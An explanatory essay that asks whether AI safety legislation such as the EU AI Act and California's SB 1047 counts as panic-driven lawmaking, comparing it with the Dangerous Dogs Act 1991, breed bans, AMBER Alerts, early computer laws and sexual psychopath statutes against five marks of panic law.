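# Is AI safety legislation panic-driven lawmaking?

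## What is panic-driven lawmaking, and which AI measures are said to be examples?

Panic-driven lawmaking is the passing of laws under pressure from public alarm that is out of proportion to the danger. Researchers in the sociology of crime use the idea to explain why legislatures sometimes act within weeks of a shocking event and produce a law that works badly. The usual example is Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which Hallsworth (2011), in *Then They Came for the Dogs!*, calls a "knee-jerk response" to a scare about pit bulls. Since 2023, critics of AI regulation have made the same criticism of measures meant to keep advanced AI safe, above all the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. A critic who says "panic" may mean that the public is too alarmed or that a particular law resulted from that alarm, and those claims need different evidence.

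### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972, in a study of Britain's reaction to seaside skirmishes between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) sets out the steps in Cohen's account. First, a condition, episode or group of people becomes "defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The press portrays the threat in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities devise a way of coping or fall back on an old one. The threat then fades or gets worse. Cohen thought the legal measures that followed the skirmishes were as much ritual as remedy. Parliament toughened a drugs law that was already on its way, and a measure on criminal damage was a direct response.

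In 1994, two other sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, turned the sequence Cohen described into a checklist of five criteria. Concern means people worry much more than before about what some group is doing, as polls, press coverage or lobbying can show. Hostility means they come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society. Consensus means society, or a sizeable segment of it, agrees that the threat is real and that the group is to blame. Disproportion means the worry exceeds what the objective harm would justify. Volatility means the alarm starts and subsides suddenly.

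Disproportion matters most, and it is also the hardest to show. Garland (2008) points out in *On the concept of moral panic* that outsiders apply the label, while the people who are alarmed think they are responding sensibly. Disputes over proportion become nearly impossible to settle when the threat is only potential, because nobody can count harms that have not happened yet. Even a specialist can wrongly presume that people are overreacting. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet and concluded that the problem was real and neglected.

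AI also fits the checklist's hostility and consensus criteria awkwardly. Hostility requires what Cohen called a "folk devil", usually a weak or marginal group, but here people fear a technology sold by some of the world's richest companies. Consensus is doubtful because, as Garland observes, the targets of moral campaigns can increasingly answer back, which makes many modern scares look more like culture wars. AI companies and their allies answer back very effectively. The looser everyday definition is still useful: a moral panic is an episode in which people come to see a person, group or thing as a threat to society, and their alarm is out of proportion to the danger.

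### From a panic to a panic law

A panic law is one whose making or content results more from such alarm than from deliberation about the problem. Writing about American sex offender registries in *Panicked Legislation*, Carpenter (2023) describes such laws as "hastily crafted and without empirically sound data or reason". Hunter and Brisbin (2007), in *Panic Policy Making*, centre their definition on speed and "sudden, unreasoning, and excessive fear and anger".

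A panic does not always produce a law. Garland gives the example of the alarm over the Teddy Boys, a youth fashion in 1950s Britain, which left little trace. Hunter and Brisbin studied Canadian and American governments that had considered banning certain dog breeds, some of which passed the bans while others voted them down. Frightening dog attacks put the bans on the agenda, but other factors decided whether they passed.

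The opposite case, in which a legislature writes a defensible law while the public is panicking, matters more for AI. Garland's example is child abuse. A panic may have forced the subject into politics, but the abuse was real and, once visible, would have led to controls with or without the panic. Logan (2025), in *The Perils of Panicked Legislation*, makes a similar objection to Carpenter. Logan agrees that sex offender registers do not work, but argues that "moral panic" suits sexual offending less well than it suited beach brawls, because sexual offending does grave harm. Logan also cites a nationwide review by Robert Lytle, who found that panics might have triggered the first registration laws but that later changes were mostly small adjustments to definitions and procedures. To show that a law is panic-driven, then, a critic has to connect the alarm to the drafting, not just show that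 voters were frightened.

Critics usually make that connection by pointing to five marks:

- Haste is a short time between the trigger (the event or wave of coverage that sets off the alarm) and enactment, with lawmakers skipping steps such as consultation, hearings or an impact assessment. Hamilton, in *Moral panic revisited*, gives an Irish case, the Proceeds of Crime Act 1996, which reached parliament within a week of a journalist's murder and became law within five.
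- Thin evidence means that legislators act without sound data on the danger or the remedy. In one survey that Logan cites, 60% of the American legislators questioned thought registration laws effective but could not name any research to support the belief.
- Overbreadth is coverage of people, products or conduct that do not pose the danger the law names, as when Michigan put people convicted of non-sexual crimes on its sex-offender register.
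- Symbolism means that a law works mainly as a display of action and has little effect on the danger. Carpenter compares it to making airline passengers take off their shoes.
- Early revision is amendment, delay, narrowing or repeal within a few years of enactment.

These symptoms can mislead in both directions. A sound law may pass quickly, and the American registers have grown for thirty years without being scaled back early on.

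### Who makes the accusation, and who disputes it

An early version of the charge concerned AI laws that nobody had yet written. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Grady and Castro argued in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) had entered a familiar "tech panic cycle". In this cycle, fear of a new technology rises while few people have used it, peaks amid sensational coverage, and falls once the public gets used to it. They wrote that policymakers should "hit pause" on any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the "hysteria" had passed. Their evidence is historical. For example, Victorian newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed jazz for tooth decay.

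Grady and Castro draw more from this history than it supports. The worst fears about books, records and films all came to nothing, but a sample made up only of false alarms cannot show how often alarms are false. They also say that policymakers in those earlier episodes were unlikely to do much to restrict the technology. So most of these panics did not lead to panic-driven laws, which makes them a weak guide to the laws a frightened legislature would write.

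Looking back on the year in Techdirt's *2024* (2024), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt described an "AI panic" that had peaked and begun to backfire, with "two cautionary tales", the EU AI Act and SB 1047. In Weiss-Blatt's account, "Doomers scare the hell out of people", the fear builds support for strict rules, and those who listened come to regret it. The fear is that AI could wipe out humanity, and Weiss-Blatt traces it to a network of organisations with $1.6 billion from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. People in the network were involved in both measures. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, pressed the EU to bring general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) into the AI Act. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety worked on SB 1047 with its sponsor, the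 state senator Scott Wiener.

That is evidence of access, which lobbyists of every kind have. It remains to be shown that fear displaced deliberation in Brussels or Sacramento. Several of the most alarming items on Weiss-Blatt's list, such as jail terms for people who release certain models, are campaigners' proposals, so they are better evidence of what campaigners want than of what any statute does. The charge of panic-driven lawmaking should be judged by what the legislatures did.

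Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue instead that the law has done too little. They write that no regulation yet holds AI developers accountable for the negative effects of their models, including false outputs, discrimination and copyright infringement. They also list initiatives in the EU, the United States, South Korea and elsewhere, so their complaint is about accountability for harm rather than a lack of initiatives.

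Luccioni and LaCroix agree that there is a moral panic about AI and blame the companies for it. They argue that a chief executive who warns that a product might end civilisation is also advertising its power, and that heavy rules may keep smaller rivals out. Weiss-Blatt blames philanthropists and the groups they fund. Grady and Castro blame activists seeking funding, older industries under threat and a press seeking clicks. People who agree that there is a panic therefore disagree about who is spreading it and whether it leads to too much law or too little.

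### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Much of the disputed law applies only to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable", because a company needs to know whether a duty applies to it, ideally before the model exists. They have therefore used the amount of arithmetic needed to train the model, which engineers can estimate in advance. Training uses a large amount of data to adjust the model's internal numbers repeatedly, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, above which a legal duty begins.

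Two thresholds for training computation recur. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and attaches extra duties to it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its reporting requirement at 10^26, ten times as much. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second without pause, would need about twelve days to reach 10^25 and nearly four months to reach 10^26. It would pass 10^23, the level above which the Center for AI Safety once proposed to ban open-source models, in under three hours.

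A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that the computation behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months, a pace at which it grows tenfold in about twenty months. When the Future of Life Institute proposed strict rules for models above 10^25 operations, it could say that fewer than ten existing systems would qualify, but that number was bound to rise. The proposed ban at 10^23 would have covered Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and Techdirt quotes the investor Krishnan Rohit mocking such limits: "It's always just a bit higher than where we are today". The amount of computation used to build a model is also only a rough guide to what the model can do, and a rougher one to what harm it might cause. A threshold can guard against overbreadth by exempting small developers, but only while someone keeps the number up to date.

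### What force the measures have

The disputed measures also differ in legal weight. A statute binds everyone within its terms until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An EU regulation such as the AI Act is the European counterpart and applies directly in every member state. A vetoed bill binds nobody, though it shows what a legislature was willing to pass. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It must rest on powers the Constitution or Congress has already granted, it affects private companies mostly through the agencies that carry it out, and the next president can cancel it. An agency directive is narrower still. A department issues it under an existing legal power to tell particular officials or firms what to do, and can withdraw it later.

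The marks of panic-driven lawmaking apply differently to executive orders. A president can sign an order without a hearing, so the lack of one is weaker evidence of panic than it would be for a statute. A successor's reversal of an order may also reflect an election more than any flaw in the drafting.

| Date | Place | Step | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | EU | European Commission proposes the AI Act | Proposed regulation |
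| 30 October 2023 | United States | President Biden signs Order 14110 | Executive order |
| 9 December 2023 | EU | Negotiators agree on the AI Act | Provisional deal |
| 7 February 2024 | California | Senator Wiener introduces SB 1047 | Bill |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force, with duties to follow in stages | Regulation |
| 29 September 2024 | California | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Vetoed bill |
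| 20 January 2025 | United States | President Trump revokes Order 14110 | Executive order |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose AI models begin | Regulation |
| 29 September 2025 | California | Governor Newsom signs SB 53, on frontier models | Statute |
| 19 November 2025 | EU | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, to delay and amend parts of the AI Act | Proposed regulation |
| 11 December 2025 | United States | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Executive order |
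| December 2025 | New York | Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act, on frontier models | Statute |
| 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus becomes law | Regulation |
| 2026 | Illinois | State enacts a frontier-AI law | Statute |
| Autumn 2026 | United States | President Trump issues orders on AI and, on 4 October, announces an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" | Presidential action |

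## What did the Dangerous Dogs Act and other laws blamed on panic have in common?

The recurring feature of laws that critics blame on panic is that lawmakers had little evidence their chosen remedy would work. The speed of lawmaking varied widely. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 became law eleven weeks after the attack that prompted it, while others took up to seven years. One dog ban in Nova Scotia followed no local attack and no public alarm.

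### Eleven weeks in 1991

On 8 May 1991 two American pit bull terriers attacked Frank Tempest and left him with severe facial injuries. A pit bull then attacked its owners' two-year-old granddaughter, and on 18 May another badly injured Rucksana Khan, a six-year-old from Bradford. The government stopped imports of the dogs at midnight on 21 May. The next afternoon the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, told the Commons that he would ban breeding and owning them too. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament's debates, he hoped the ban would "pass quickly into law".

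The idea had been around for years. Peter Hardy, a Labour MP, said he had asked for an import ban eight years earlier. Labour had proposed similar controls in March 1990, and the government had voted them down. On 14 May, four days before the attack on Rucksana Khan, the MP Terry Lewis tabled a motion, *Control Of Dangerous Breeds Of Dogs* (UK Parliament, 1991), that called for the "humane destruction" of two types of fighting dog, pit bulls and Japanese tosas. Ministers had known about the danger for years, and the attacks made it much harder for them to keep doing nothing.

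Ministers had also consulted the public, mostly about tougher rules for irresponsible owners of any breed. A paper proposed these rules in June 1990, and they led to the Act's offence of letting a dog be dangerously out of control in a public place. Consultation on the breed ban consisted of about three weeks of talks with the RSPCA (an animal welfare charity), the Kennel Club, the veterinary bodies and others. According to Hansard, Baker told the Commons in the second-reading debate that these groups supported getting rid of fighting dogs. The bill changed during those weeks. On 22 May 1991 Baker had expected to have the dogs put down unless someone could persuade him that neutering made them safe. By 10 June he was offering an exemption to owners who neutered, marked and insured their dogs and kept them muzzled in public.

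Baker presented the bill on 4 June. On 10 June the Commons took all its main stages in one sitting, under a "guillotine", a motion that sets a deadline for each stage. Hansard's *Business Committee* shows that MPs had until 10 pm to debate the bill's principle, until 3 am to go through it in detail and until 4 am to finish. They did not reach the clause banning fighting dogs until 1.15 am. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 10 June 1991* (1991) shows that they used about 20,000 words arguing over the timetable and 13,000 on that clause, and its index lists no separate debate on any later clause.

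That night probably explains why some accounts have the Act passing in a day, though the bill took another six weeks. Even Lord Houghton, who tried to amend the Act three years later, told the Lords that it "was passed on 10th June 1991" (Hansard 1994). The Lords debated the bill on 25 June and on 10, 18 and 23 July, and removed wording that could have let owners claim compensation for killing their dogs themselves. Hansard records that when the Commons accepted that change on 24 July, the Labour MP Robin Corbett complained that the guillotine had kept MPs from discussing the point. The Act received Royal Assent on 25 July and was fully in force by 12 August, though owners had until 30 November to get rid of a banned dog or obtain an exemption.

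John MacGregor, the Leader of the House, defended the hurry mainly by working back from that November date. Owners needed some months after Royal Assent to choose between having a dog put down and seeking an exemption. If Parliament missed the summer recess, MacGregor said, the ownership ban might be delayed until the end of February. He also feared that breeders would exploit any delay, and that an import ban without a matching domestic ban would breach Britain's international obligations.

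Some MPs suspected other motives. The Conservative Nicholas Budgen spoke of "pressure from popular newspapers", which MacGregor denied. David Winnick, a Labour MP, found it strange to limit debate on a bill that both sides supported. He suggested that ministers feared growing support for a national dog register, which the government opposed. If Winnick was right, party management explains some of the haste that people now attribute to panic.

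### How good was the case for a ban?

Parliament had one useful set of figures, which attributed 111 of London's 465 serious dog attacks in the previous year to pit bulls. MPs put the number of pit bulls in the whole country at between 5,000 and a little over 10,000, out of several million dogs. On those figures, a type that made up well under 1% of Britain's dogs had carried out 24% of London's serious attacks, which is a reasonable basis for singling it out, although the Liberal Democrat MP Robert Maclennan said the government was therefore tackling only a quarter of the problem.

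However, the breed labels may have been unreliable. In the late-night debate recorded in Hansard, an MP reported hearing that police forces did not normally record the breed. Witnesses to a savage attack may also be quick to call the dog a pit bull.

There was less evidence that a ban would work. When Baker announced the ban, he quoted an animal psychologist, Roger Mugford, who had said "All pit bulls go bad", but cited no study of places that had tried one. There was little experience to study, since the first American ban dated from 1980 and Winnipeg had passed Canada's first only the year before Baker's announcement.

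The choice of dogs looks odd at first glance. Baker banned the Japanese tosa although he understood there was only one in the country. On the day of Royal Assent he signed *The Dangerous Dogs (Designated Types) Order 1991*, which added two fighting types, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. But he left out rottweilers, two of which had killed a Scottish girl, Kelly Lynch, about two years earlier.

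Baker answered both points. The RSPCA and the Kennel Club would not support a ban on rottweilers, an established breed with many owners. The tosa was easy to ban because it was so rare, and Baker argued that if the government had acted on pit bulls in 1976, it would have had no problem in 1991. Banning an animal that almost nobody owns affects few people, so the lack of past attacks by tosas in Britain is weak evidence that he was panicking.

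The Act's wording was overbroad. Baker admitted that nobody could define a pit bull scientifically, because it is a cross-breed. The Act therefore covers "any dog of the type known as the pit bull terrier", and presumes that a dog is of a banned type unless its owner proves otherwise. In 1993 the High Court held, in *R v Knightsbridge Crown Court, ex parte Dunne*, that "type" is wider than "breed". A dog qualifies if it has a substantial number of the physical characteristics in an American breeders' standard. A placid mongrel could therefore count as a pit bull because of its shape, making its owner a criminal. A-LAW's *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) cites a later case, *R v Bogdal*, in which the court called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute".

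### The amendments

Parliament softened the Act within six years. At first, courts had to order the destruction of any dog they found to be of a banned type and without an exemption. The Kennel Club's *Dangerous dogs* explains that a 1997 amending Act ended mandatory destruction and reopened the index of exempted dogs, so courts could spare dogs they thought harmless. People expect panic laws to be revised early in this way, and the 1997 Act changed the part of the original that ministers had prepared most quickly.

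Others wanted a broader law. In November 1993, after a dog killed another child, the MP Graham Allen tabled a motion, *Control Of Dangerous Dogs (No.2)* (UK Parliament, 1993), that called the Act "totally inadequate" and asked ministers to consider a wider law, with registration and insurance for all dogs. Parliament did not bring in a register, but in 2014 it extended the out-of-control offence to private property, including the owner's home, and raised the maximum sentence to fourteen years when a dog kills someone.

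The breed list also grew. On 15 September 2023, the day after two dogs fatally attacked Ian Price in Staffordshire, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised to ban the XL Bully, a heavy American dog bred partly from pit bulls. From 31 December 2023 nobody in England and Wales could sell, breed or give one away, and from 1 February 2024 owners needed an exemption to keep one. Ministers did this by order, using the power that Baker had taken in 1991. A private member's bill of March 2025 would require them to hold a public consultation and publish three years of data on deaths before adding another type (UK Parliament, 2025).

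Of the three main changes, only the one in 1997 relaxed the law. Successive governments have kept the breed ban for more than thirty years, which is evidence against the idea that Parliament regretted it once the alarm had passed. But they may have kept it only because ministers fear being blamed for the next attack.

### Dog attacks since 1991

Dog attacks did not fall after the Dangerous Dogs Act. John Tulloch, a veterinary epidemiologist, and colleagues found that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 1998 to about 15 in 2018, and that the increase was among adults. Deaths averaged about three a year in England and Wales between 2001 and 2021, too few for one year's change to mean much. The RSPCA (2024), which campaigns against breed bans, concludes that the evidence suggests bans do not reduce bites.

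These figures cannot show whether the Act failed, because nobody knows what would have happened without it; Britain might have acquired many more pit bulls. The number of dogs, how often people report bites and which breeds are popular all change for reasons unrelated to the Act. Baker told MPs, for example, that new registrations of rottweilers had fallen by more than two thirds between 1989 and 1990, with no ban on the breed. A rise in bites by dogs of all kinds is also very weak evidence about a law against a few types.

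A Spanish study shows how hard it is to judge a breed ban from bite figures. According to a newsletter from ABA, researchers in Aragon found that the breeds covered by a 1999 law caused 2.4% of reported bites before it and 3.5% afterwards. They called the law fundamentally flawed. But even a perfect ban on those breeds would have prevented at most 2.4% of reported bites, and the breeds' share could have risen without their causing more bites. In addition, British ministers had wanted to prevent maulings, which are largely hidden in a count of all bites.

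Comparing places that have bans with similar places that don't is more informative. The National Canine Research Council, an advocacy group, describes a 2024 study that matched Missouri communities with and without breed laws by population, estimated dog ownership and housing. The group reports that the study found no effect on public safety, and says that more than a dozen Missouri communities have dropped their laws. The legal scholar Ann Schiavone similarly argues in *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* that American breed laws regulate fear and not risk. Together, these sources are decent evidence that breed bans do little to reduce bites, but weaker evidence on whether bans prevent the rare attacks that kill or maim.

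*Assessing the Dangerous Dogs Act* (Hood, Baldwin and Rothstein, 2000) asks in its subtitle when a regulatory law fails. For this Act, the answer depends a lot on the test used. Baker's stated aim was to rid the country of fighting dogs. By that test the Act fell short, because pit bulls are still here even though it made them illegal to breed or sell. The Act was plainly inadequate as a general policy on dog bites, but the breed ban was never meant to be one.

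Police enforcement in the 1990s was also "patchy", according to the political scientists Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood, whose finding Harding (2022) reports in *Responses to the issue of status dogs*. The Act still had real consequences for the owners it caught. Hallsworth, a fierce critic, cites an estimate that the authorities seized and killed about 1,000 dogs under it. *Dogs and the Criminology of Control* (Lawson, 2019) describes dog policy in England and Wales as expressive and symbolic, which is only half right given these consequences.

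### Breed bans in North America

A panic theory of lawmaking should predict which frightened places will pass a ban. Hunter and Brisbin set out to test one on breed bans in Canada and the United States. In their model, a sudden injury frightens people, and the press presents it as a sign of worse to come and repeats the story until other explanations disappear. A small group of officials then chooses a familiar remedy, considering few alternatives and giving little thought to enforcement. Once the public has lost interest, the people burdened by the law go to court or campaign for repeal.

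In 2006 Hunter and Brisbin questioned officials, campaigners and reporters in places that had considered bans, and surveyed 2,124 members of the public. The officials rejected the theory outright and described their bans as routine, rational responses to longstanding public demand.

Politicians have reason to say that, but the other evidence did not fit the theory well either. Only 14.9% of those surveyed strongly supported breed bans, and 31.3% were undecided. Officials in three of the municipalities that replied knew of no local attack. One of the three had seen no public outcry either and wanted to prevent any possibility of attacks.

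In the case studies, the laws did not match the severity of the attacks. After three rottweilers killed a four-year-old boy in New Brunswick in March 2003, a legislator proposed a ban. The government blamed the death on careless owners and poor supervision, the two main parties had almost equal numbers of seats, and a task force took over the issue. By February 2007 the province had enacted none of the task force's 24 recommendations. In Wheeling, West Virginia, a loose rottweiler knocked a woman down and a pit bull mix killed a pet rabbit. The city council required owners of pit bulls and several other types of dog to sterilise them, install special fencing and buy liability insurance, although most of the people who testified objected. Guysborough County in Nova Scotia banned pit bulls in 1995 even though there had been no attack. One local politician had urged the ban and, according to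 Hunter and Brisbin's interviews, may have been afraid of large dogs.

Ontario's pit bull ban looks closest to the popular idea of a panic law, but Hunter and Brisbin found no wave of public fear. Two pit bull attacks made the news in August 2004, and within weeks the attorney general, Michael Bryant, was promoting a ban. When a reporter showed him pictures of dogs, he could not pick out the pit bull. Opposition politicians accused him of inventing a crisis to distract from other troubles.

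The province also held four days of hearings, and most of the 106 witnesses or groups of witnesses opposed the bill. One witness, the mother of a girl killed by a bull mastiff, said the ban would not have saved her daughter. The governing party refused to rewrite the ban and used its majority to pass it. On a checklist that covers only skipped steps, Ontario would score well for holding hearings, even though they made little difference to the outcome.

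The councils of Olathe and Lee's Summit, two Kansas City suburbs, decided against bans after hearing expert evidence, during a summer when the *Kansas City Star* ran pit bull stories almost daily. Hunter and Brisbin concluded that their model was useful but too simple, because it left out how easily one or two powerful people can push a law through, with or without a panic.

Lodge and Hood (2002) reached a compatible view in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies*, which compares several western European countries, with Britain and Germany in most detail. They argue that a single bite can leave politicians with a "forced choice", in which they must be seen to act, and can also remove the obstacles that normally slow a policy down. Institutions still shape what politicians then do. The Dangerous Dogs Act is still open to criticism on this view, but some of the blame shifts from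 public emotion to a system in which a government with a majority could take a bill through the Commons in one night.

### Crime control theater

The American criminologist Timothy Griffin and the psychologist Monica Miller use the term "crime control theater" for measures that look like a response to crime but do little about it. Their main example is the AMBER Alert, an urgent public appeal for help in finding an abducted child. Police and broadcasters around Dallas set up the first system after the 1996 kidnapping and murder of nine-year-old Amber Hagerman, and Congress put a national programme into law in 2003. The idea is hard to oppose, but an alert can save a child from a murderous stranger only if police learn of the abduction, judge it correctly on scant information and reach the public almost at once, and someone then sees the child.

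*Amber Alerts As Security Theater* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a press account of a study by Griffin's team of hundreds of abductions between 2003 and 2006. Most AMBER Alerts played no part in the child's return, and the successes were generally custody disputes in which the child was in no danger. *Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes* (Griffin, 2010) examined 333 cases publicized as successes and found that few involved a clear threat to the child's life.

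The later study is more damaging, because advocates had every reason to publicise their best cases. But it does not show that alerts never save anyone. A cheap system that rescues a child once in several years may be worth having, and a custody dispute can turn violent. Jessup and Miller (2015), in *Fear, Hype, and Stereotypes*, worry more about the side effects of overselling the system. Parents may assume that the government has dealt with child abduction, and the focus on strangers draws attention away from relatives, who commit the vast majority of abductions.

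AMBER Alerts also show that a measure can be mostly symbolic without being hasty or oppressive. The federal law came seven years after the murder, and the alerts ban nothing.

### Two computer laws

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Members of Congress discussed the film in hearings, and a 1984 House committee report treated its portrayal of automatic dialling as realistic. In October 1984 Congress passed the first federal computer crime statute, which it expanded two years later as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress had reasons to act besides the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, and in 1983 a group of young people from Milwaukee broke into computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory and a cancer hospital. The original statute was fairly narrow, covering mainly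 government computers, state secrets and financial records. Later Congresses widened it until it covered almost any computer connected to the internet, and prosecutors argued that people broke it if they were allowed to use a system but did so for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money. Most of the overbreadth came long after the film, through amendments that attracted far less attention.

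The Communications Decency Act 1996 fits the idea of a panic law much better. Senator James Exon wanted to make it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. To win over colleagues, he showed them a binder of pornography printed from the internet, and in June 1995 the Senate adopted the proposal by 84 votes to 16. *Time* magazine's "Cyberporn" cover, based on a student's study that other researchers quickly discredited, appeared too late to influence that vote, but it fed the debate before President Clinton signed the law in February 1996. Congress had added these provisions to a much larger telecommunications bill either after the hearings on it had ended or during floor debate. In June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down the bans on indecent and patently offensive material because they would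 have suppressed a great deal of speech between adults. The panic label does not fit the whole Act, however. Section 230 shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and it became one of the foundations of the commercial internet.

### The laws against the five marks

Thin evidence is the only mark in the table that every law has at least in part. Critics chose most of these examples because they already thought the laws were bad, so the table cannot show how many sound laws have the same marks.

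| Law | Haste | Thin evidence | Overbreadth | Symbolism | Early revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 | Yes: eleven weeks, with one night for the main Commons stages | Partly: some data on attacks, little on whether bans work | Yes: a dog's looks decide | Partly: patchy enforcement, but real penalties | Yes: softened in 1997, though widened in 2014 and 2023 |
| North American breed bans | Mixed: Ontario held hearings, while Guysborough acted quietly | Yes | Yes, for the same reason | Often | Mixed: Vancouver repealed its law, while Winnipeg kept its ban |
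| AMBER Alerts | No: seven years to a federal law | Yes | No: the alerts ban nothing | Mostly | No |
| US computer crime law, 1984 and 1986 | No: sixteen months after the film, seven years after the first bill | Partly: real break-ins, few figures | Later: amendments widened it | No: prosecutors use it | Expanded after two years; the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 |
| Communications Decency Act 1996, indecency provisions | Partly: about a year, but added outside the hearings | Yes | Yes: it covered lawful speech between adults | Unclear: courts blocked it too soon to tell | Yes: struck down after sixteen months |

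## How can a panic law be told from one that was merely fast?

The most useful check is when lawmakers wrote a disputed clause and what reasons they gave for it. Rushing an old, much-argued bill through after a disaster is quite different from inventing a remedy that week. The five marks help identify laws that deserve this check, but they are weaker as proof, because each has ordinary causes and some may appear almost as often in sound laws as in bad ones.

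### Measuring the five marks

| Mark | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Time from trigger to enactment, time from first draft to enactment, and the usual steps that lawmakers skipped | The same legislature's normal timetable and procedure |
| Thin evidence | Data and studies that lawmakers had before the vote, with separate scores for the danger and the remedy | The evidence behind the same legislature's other safety laws |
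| Overbreadth | The share of people, products or conduct under the law that do not pose the danger it names | The share under the narrowest definition that officials could have enforced |
| Symbolism | Money, staff, cases and changes in behaviour | What the sponsors promised, and results in similar places without the law |
| Early revision | Changes within about five years, with who asked for each and why | How often the legislature amends laws of similar length and complexity |

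Whether a law passed quickly depends on how long its legislature usually takes. EU laws that the Parliament and the member states agreed at first reading between 2014 and 2019 took about eighteen months on average. In California, legislators introduce most bills by February and must finish with them by the end of August or mid-September, depending on the year. Eight months from introduction to becoming law is therefore normal in California but would be unusually quick in the EU.

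Copying an existing law also saves drafting time. Hunter and Brisbin found that Ontario's government took its definition of a pit bull from Winnipeg's 1990 bylaw, which by then had been enforced for fourteen years. But Ontario left out Winnipeg's rules on licensing and owners' responsibility, so it adopted the ban without much of the system around it. A copied law is reassuring only if somebody has checked how the original worked and the copier has kept the parts that mattered.

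Political ambition can also speed up lawmaking. A councillor in Independence, Missouri, who wanted to be mayor reintroduced a dog breed ban as an emergency measure after the council had voted it down, according to Hunter and Brisbin's sources.

The American "sexual psychopath" laws are a good test of the other marks because so many records of them survive. These laws let courts send people to locked hospitals indefinitely if psychiatrists judged them sexually dangerous. By 1967, twenty-six states and the District of Columbia had passed one, according to Lave's *Only Yesterday* (2009).

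Lawmakers had poor evidence about the danger. FBI figures put rapes known to the police at 7.2 per 100,000 people in 1935 and 13.2 in 1955, but Lave explains that more police forces were sending in reports over time and that some big cities had improved their record-keeping. The FBI now warns against comparing those years. It published no figures on child molestation, the crime people feared most. Lawmakers are at fault if they fail to look for evidence, but not if they lack figures that nobody had collected, though it is hard to judge whether a law is proportionate without such figures.

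One way to measure a law's overbreadth is to look at whom it caught. Legislators passed the sexual psychopath laws out of fear of child murderers and violent rapists. Of the first 83 people committed in New Jersey, 29 had been charged with open lewdness and 12 with rape. Sodomy accounted for 60 of Indiana's first 108 commitments, and half of the 62 people Illinois committed between 1938 and 1952 were non-violent. *The Harmless Psychopath* (George, 2015) describes a Michigan court that committed a man for a private act with a consenting adult. The psychiatrists conceded that he had never shown any sexual interest in children but thought he might develop one.

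Some of this breadth was deliberate. In 1938 the Los Angeles police chief set up a sex-crime bureau on the theory that every minor sex offender was a potential major one. If that theory were true, a law covering flashers and peeping toms would have been prudent. Morris Ploscowe, a legal expert on sex crime, disputed this in 1951, writing that most minor offenders do not go on to commit atrocious crimes. When lawmakers give a reason for covering a wide group, the test is whether they had grounds to believe it. Breadth is more suspicious when nobody in the debate defended it.

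The same records show that nearly identical laws can differ widely in how symbolic they are. California committed 435 people in its law's first ten years and Minnesota more than 200, while Illinois committed 16 and New Hampshire none. An official in New Hampshire said that the state had no treatment facilities, which suggests that legislators had not thought about how the law would work. Elsewhere, prosecutors may have been the cause. Lave reports that they preferred to win prison sentences and kept the psychopath laws for cases in which they lacked the evidence to convict. Rare use of a law therefore does not always mean that legislators passed it as an empty gesture.

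Early revision has the widest range of causes. Legislators may be correcting a mistake, giving in to an industry, undoing the work of the party they just beat, or carrying out a review that the original law required. In Halifax, Nova Scotia, the cause was a municipal merger. One district had restricted pit bulls, its neighbours had not, and the new regional council had to settle on one set of rules. A committee of vets and animal control officers advised against singling out breeds, and the council dropped the restriction, with no press attention. Someone who treated every amendment as a sign of failure would wrongly count the original restriction as a failed law.

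Bad laws can also last. Between 1943 and 1953, nine of the states with sexual psychopath laws set up commissions to study them or propose new ones. Most of the commissions objected to treating consensual sodomy as psychopathy, but George finds that their efforts to change the law often failed. *Reconstructing Sex Offenders as Mentally Ill* (Alexander, 1997) reports that most states repealed their laws only in the 1960s, after experts had come to agree that these offenders were not mentally ill. That was twenty years or more after many of the laws passed, far too late to count as early revision.

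### How much each mark is worth

Some signs of a panic law should count more than others, as a short calculation shows. Its numbers are invented because nobody has counted panic laws this way.

Suppose a legislature has passed 400 laws, 100 of which are panic laws, and that 90% of the panic laws and 15% of the others were passed hastily. That makes 90 hasty panic laws and 45 other hasty laws. If all we know about a law is that it was hasty, the chance that it is a panic law is 90 in 135, or 67%, compared with 25% for a law picked at random.

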